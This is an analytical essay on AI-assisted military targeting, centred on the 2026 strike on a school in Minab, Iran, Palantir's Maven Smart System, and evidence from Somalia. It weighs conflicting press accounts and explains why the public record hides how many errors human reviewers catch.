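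The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains how the building stayed on the list. American databases classified it as part of a naval facility. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

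Journalists have disagreed about who or what was to blame. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the views of former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign. In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation in a newsletter that campaigns against the Trump administration.

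| | Albergotti | The Decoder, on the Los Angeles Times' findings | Erfan, on Bloomberg's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | An analyst's note never reached the target database | Old intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff, and overreliance on AI under time pressure |
| The part AI played | Not to blame, and might have caught the error | Helped select targets at scale; some experts hope more AI will reduce errors | Cut the vetting of target lists from hours to minutes, and did not flag the outdated record |
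| Human checks before the strike | Reviewers would normally have looked again in the last 24 to 48 hours | Central Command reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether an optional check of the intelligence took place | No civilian-harm official reviewed the site |

These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Albergotti's sources explain how human analysts probably put the building on the list years before the war. Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody took it off, and mention AI as one of several causes. Albergotti's sources were describing normal practice, so their account of what reviewers "would have" done is weaker evidence than an inquiry into what the reviewers did. None of the accounts establishes that AI first proposed the school as a target. While the investigation was still going on, a writer for Lawfare argued that the problem was the Pentagon's flawed process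 for choosing targets, whether or not it included AI.

The software in dispute is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, human intelligence and other data in one program, where staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. It can also suggest targets and help choose weapons. Language models such as Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the war put AI "at the heart of American warfighting".

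According to Bloomberg's sources, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about the site. It did not, and they seem to have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound. Pilots who rely on alarms make the same error of omission. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had promised.

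Albergotti reports that computer vision can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but that reviewers normally requested this only after they had noticed something odd. A reviewer with only an old picture of the compound had no reason to request the comparison, which might have revealed the new wall.

Time was also short. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon had by then cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Air Force Times, citing Politico, gives the same figures for Central Command but applies the 90% only to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

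Ten people splitting 1,000 targets over a twelve-hour shift would have had about seven minutes for each, and one person working alone would have had 43 seconds. Seven minutes is enough to look at a recent satellite image, and by 2018 such images showed a football pitch and playground markings at the school. Time pressure on the day explains only part of the failure, because the compound had probably been on a target list for years and someone could have checked it in peacetime.

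### Whether experience would have saved the school

An experienced officer who saw only the database entry would probably have approved the strike on the school. The analyst had noticed the relevant fact in 2019, but that did not prevent the strike. Having the same analyst make the approval decision would have helped only if he or she remembered this building among thousands.

Experience could have made somebody suspicious of the database. The Decoder reports that in the mid-2010s some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. An officer who had worked with those records might have asked for the date of the picture before approving anything. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip the optional intelligence check on the first day of a campaign.

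People with this kind of experience were scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. An officer could therefore have spent twenty years at war, mostly using drones to follow individual men, and have had little practice in checking a fixed building against an old file. Central Command may still have had plenty of people who were experienced in the sense that they had served for a long time.

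It is also hard to find a point where an operator's moral judgement failed. No account suggests that anyone knew about the children and decided that their deaths were acceptable. More senior people had made the most morally significant decisions earlier, when they cut the protection staff, tolerated a database they knew to be unreliable, and ordered an attack on a scale that left little time for checking. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A person reviewing one file late in the process could not have corrected those decisions.

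Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies "that human review missed". This could work well, because software can compare every building on a list with current images, public maps and business listings before a war. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. A false alarm takes up only a few minutes of somebody's time.

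The new check will help only if the software uses sources beyond the old database. Staff may also come to assume a target is safe to strike because the software didn't flag it, as some apparently did before Minab. Adding a few mislabelled schools to the target list in an exercise would test for both problems.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven's object-detection software is older than the Maven Smart System. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examines what happened when the military introduced the software in Somalia. The version published by the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), dates the software's arrival there to December 2017, relying on the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project. The method is a simple comparison of Airwars' records for the two years before that month and the two years after.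 *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum count) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period. The remaining 19 additional deaths came from a higher average toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the earlier period had so few strikes that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

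A change in the rules could explain much of this without any AI. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Both changes would likely lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike. The military also began to make more use of private contractors.

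The change in rules also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the "before" period includes eight or nine months under the looser rules. If strikes had already become more frequent and more deadly by the autumn of 2017, Maven could not have been the cause. Splitting the earlier period at March 2017 would test this, although it would leave few strikes in each part. A better test would be a comparison with a country where the rules changed at the same time but Maven was not introduced.

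Maven's early history in Somalia is another reason for doubt. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) writes that the special operations troops who first received the software found it useless and disconnected it. They accepted it later, with a contractor's help. So for part of the "after" period, nobody was using the software that is supposed to have made the difference.

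Shabibi does not claim to show that Maven caused the deaths, and acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures fit the narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. But they are also weak evidence against Maven, because it could have prevented some deaths while the new rules caused more.

The operators who disconnected Maven may be the best example in this record of experienced people rejecting an unreliable system. Even after they began to find it useful, more than half of its detections were wrong. They knew what drone video of Somalia looked like and could see whether a box on the screen contained a truck or a bush. This fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, since the cues were regular and the feedback was immediate. Rejecting a system becomes harder as it improves. Manson quotes an officer who used the words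 "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with an algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, known as Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander misjudged who was in it. Without Maven, nobody would have had to make that judgement during the raid, and the three men might not have been attacked.

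An American strike in Somalia in 2018 resembles the example of the boy in the rocket courier's van. A man named Qasim was driving towards a truck when he saw his sister, Luul, in the passenger seat with her daughter, Mariam, on her lap. He waved and honked, but the truck kept going, and soon he heard explosions. In an investigation published by The Intercept, the Pentagon acknowledged that the strike had killed a woman and a child, but found that the attackers had followed standard procedures.

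If that finding is right, an experienced operator who also followed the procedures might have done no better. Qasim could see who was in the truck without any expertise because he was on the same road, looking through a windscreen. A better operator could have insisted on a clearer view of the cab or waited for the passengers to get out, but only if the procedures allowed her to delay a strike after months of preparation.

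### The errors that never enter a record

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a 2022 study, analysed thousands of incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen to identify how forces came to harm civilians. One way was misassociation, as when a pilot linked information about a threat to a place where there were only civilians and friendly troops, and attacked it. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines attacks that American officials described as accidents or mistakes, including the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Afghanistan that killed 42 staff and patients.

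Such collections can show how reviews fail, but not *c*, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a force carries out 20 wrongful strikes in a year. Its software may have proposed 21, of which reviewers caught one (about 5%), or 200, of which they caught 180 (90%). Investigators would find the same 20 bombed houses in both cases.

When a human reviewer correctly refuses a strike, the decision leaves little evidence. If an officer takes a baker's van off the target list, the baker never learns that he was being watched, no relatives complain, and journalists have no strike to investigate. Even the officer may not know whether she was right, because the man could have been an enemy courier. The public record therefore understates how often human reviewers prevent wrongful strikes. It also understates how often software correctly classifies a vehicle as harmless, since nobody reports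 those cases.

The same problem affects claims about what AI would have prevented. A member of the Maven team claimed that the ten people killed in the 2021 Kabul drone strike would have survived if the military had put Maven's AI on its drones sooner. It might have helped, but nobody can tell from that strike alone how the program would have classified the targeted car, or how many innocent drivers it would have flagged elsewhere.

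The record often does not establish whether software was involved. In February 2024 American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped to identify them. The attacks killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command later said it "did not know" whether software was involved. If a force cannot tell which targets came from software, it cannot compare them with those from analysts.

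The results of official inquiries can take a long time to appear, if they appear at all. In March 2026 the Pentagon began investigating the school strike in Minab and interviewed service members involved, but it had delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Bloomberg's sources said in September that the main report had been nearly complete for months.

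To learn how many errors people catch, a force would have to keep a record of every proposed target, including those it never attacked. The record would need to include whether a person or a program proposed the target, what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and the reason for any refusal. Investigators would then have to follow up some refusals as well as some strikes.

A force could also estimate the number of missed errors by having two people review the same files separately. Suppose the first finds 30 genuine errors, the second finds 20, and 12 errors are on both lists. The second reviewer has found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%. If her 20 are also 40% of all the errors, the files contain 50. Together the reviewers found 38 different errors, so they missed about 12.

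This calculation assumes that each reviewer finds errors independently of the other. When both rely on the same faulty record, they miss the same errors and the estimate is too low. Two reviewers who each had only the old database entry for the school in Minab would both have missed the error, and the calculation would not have revealed it.
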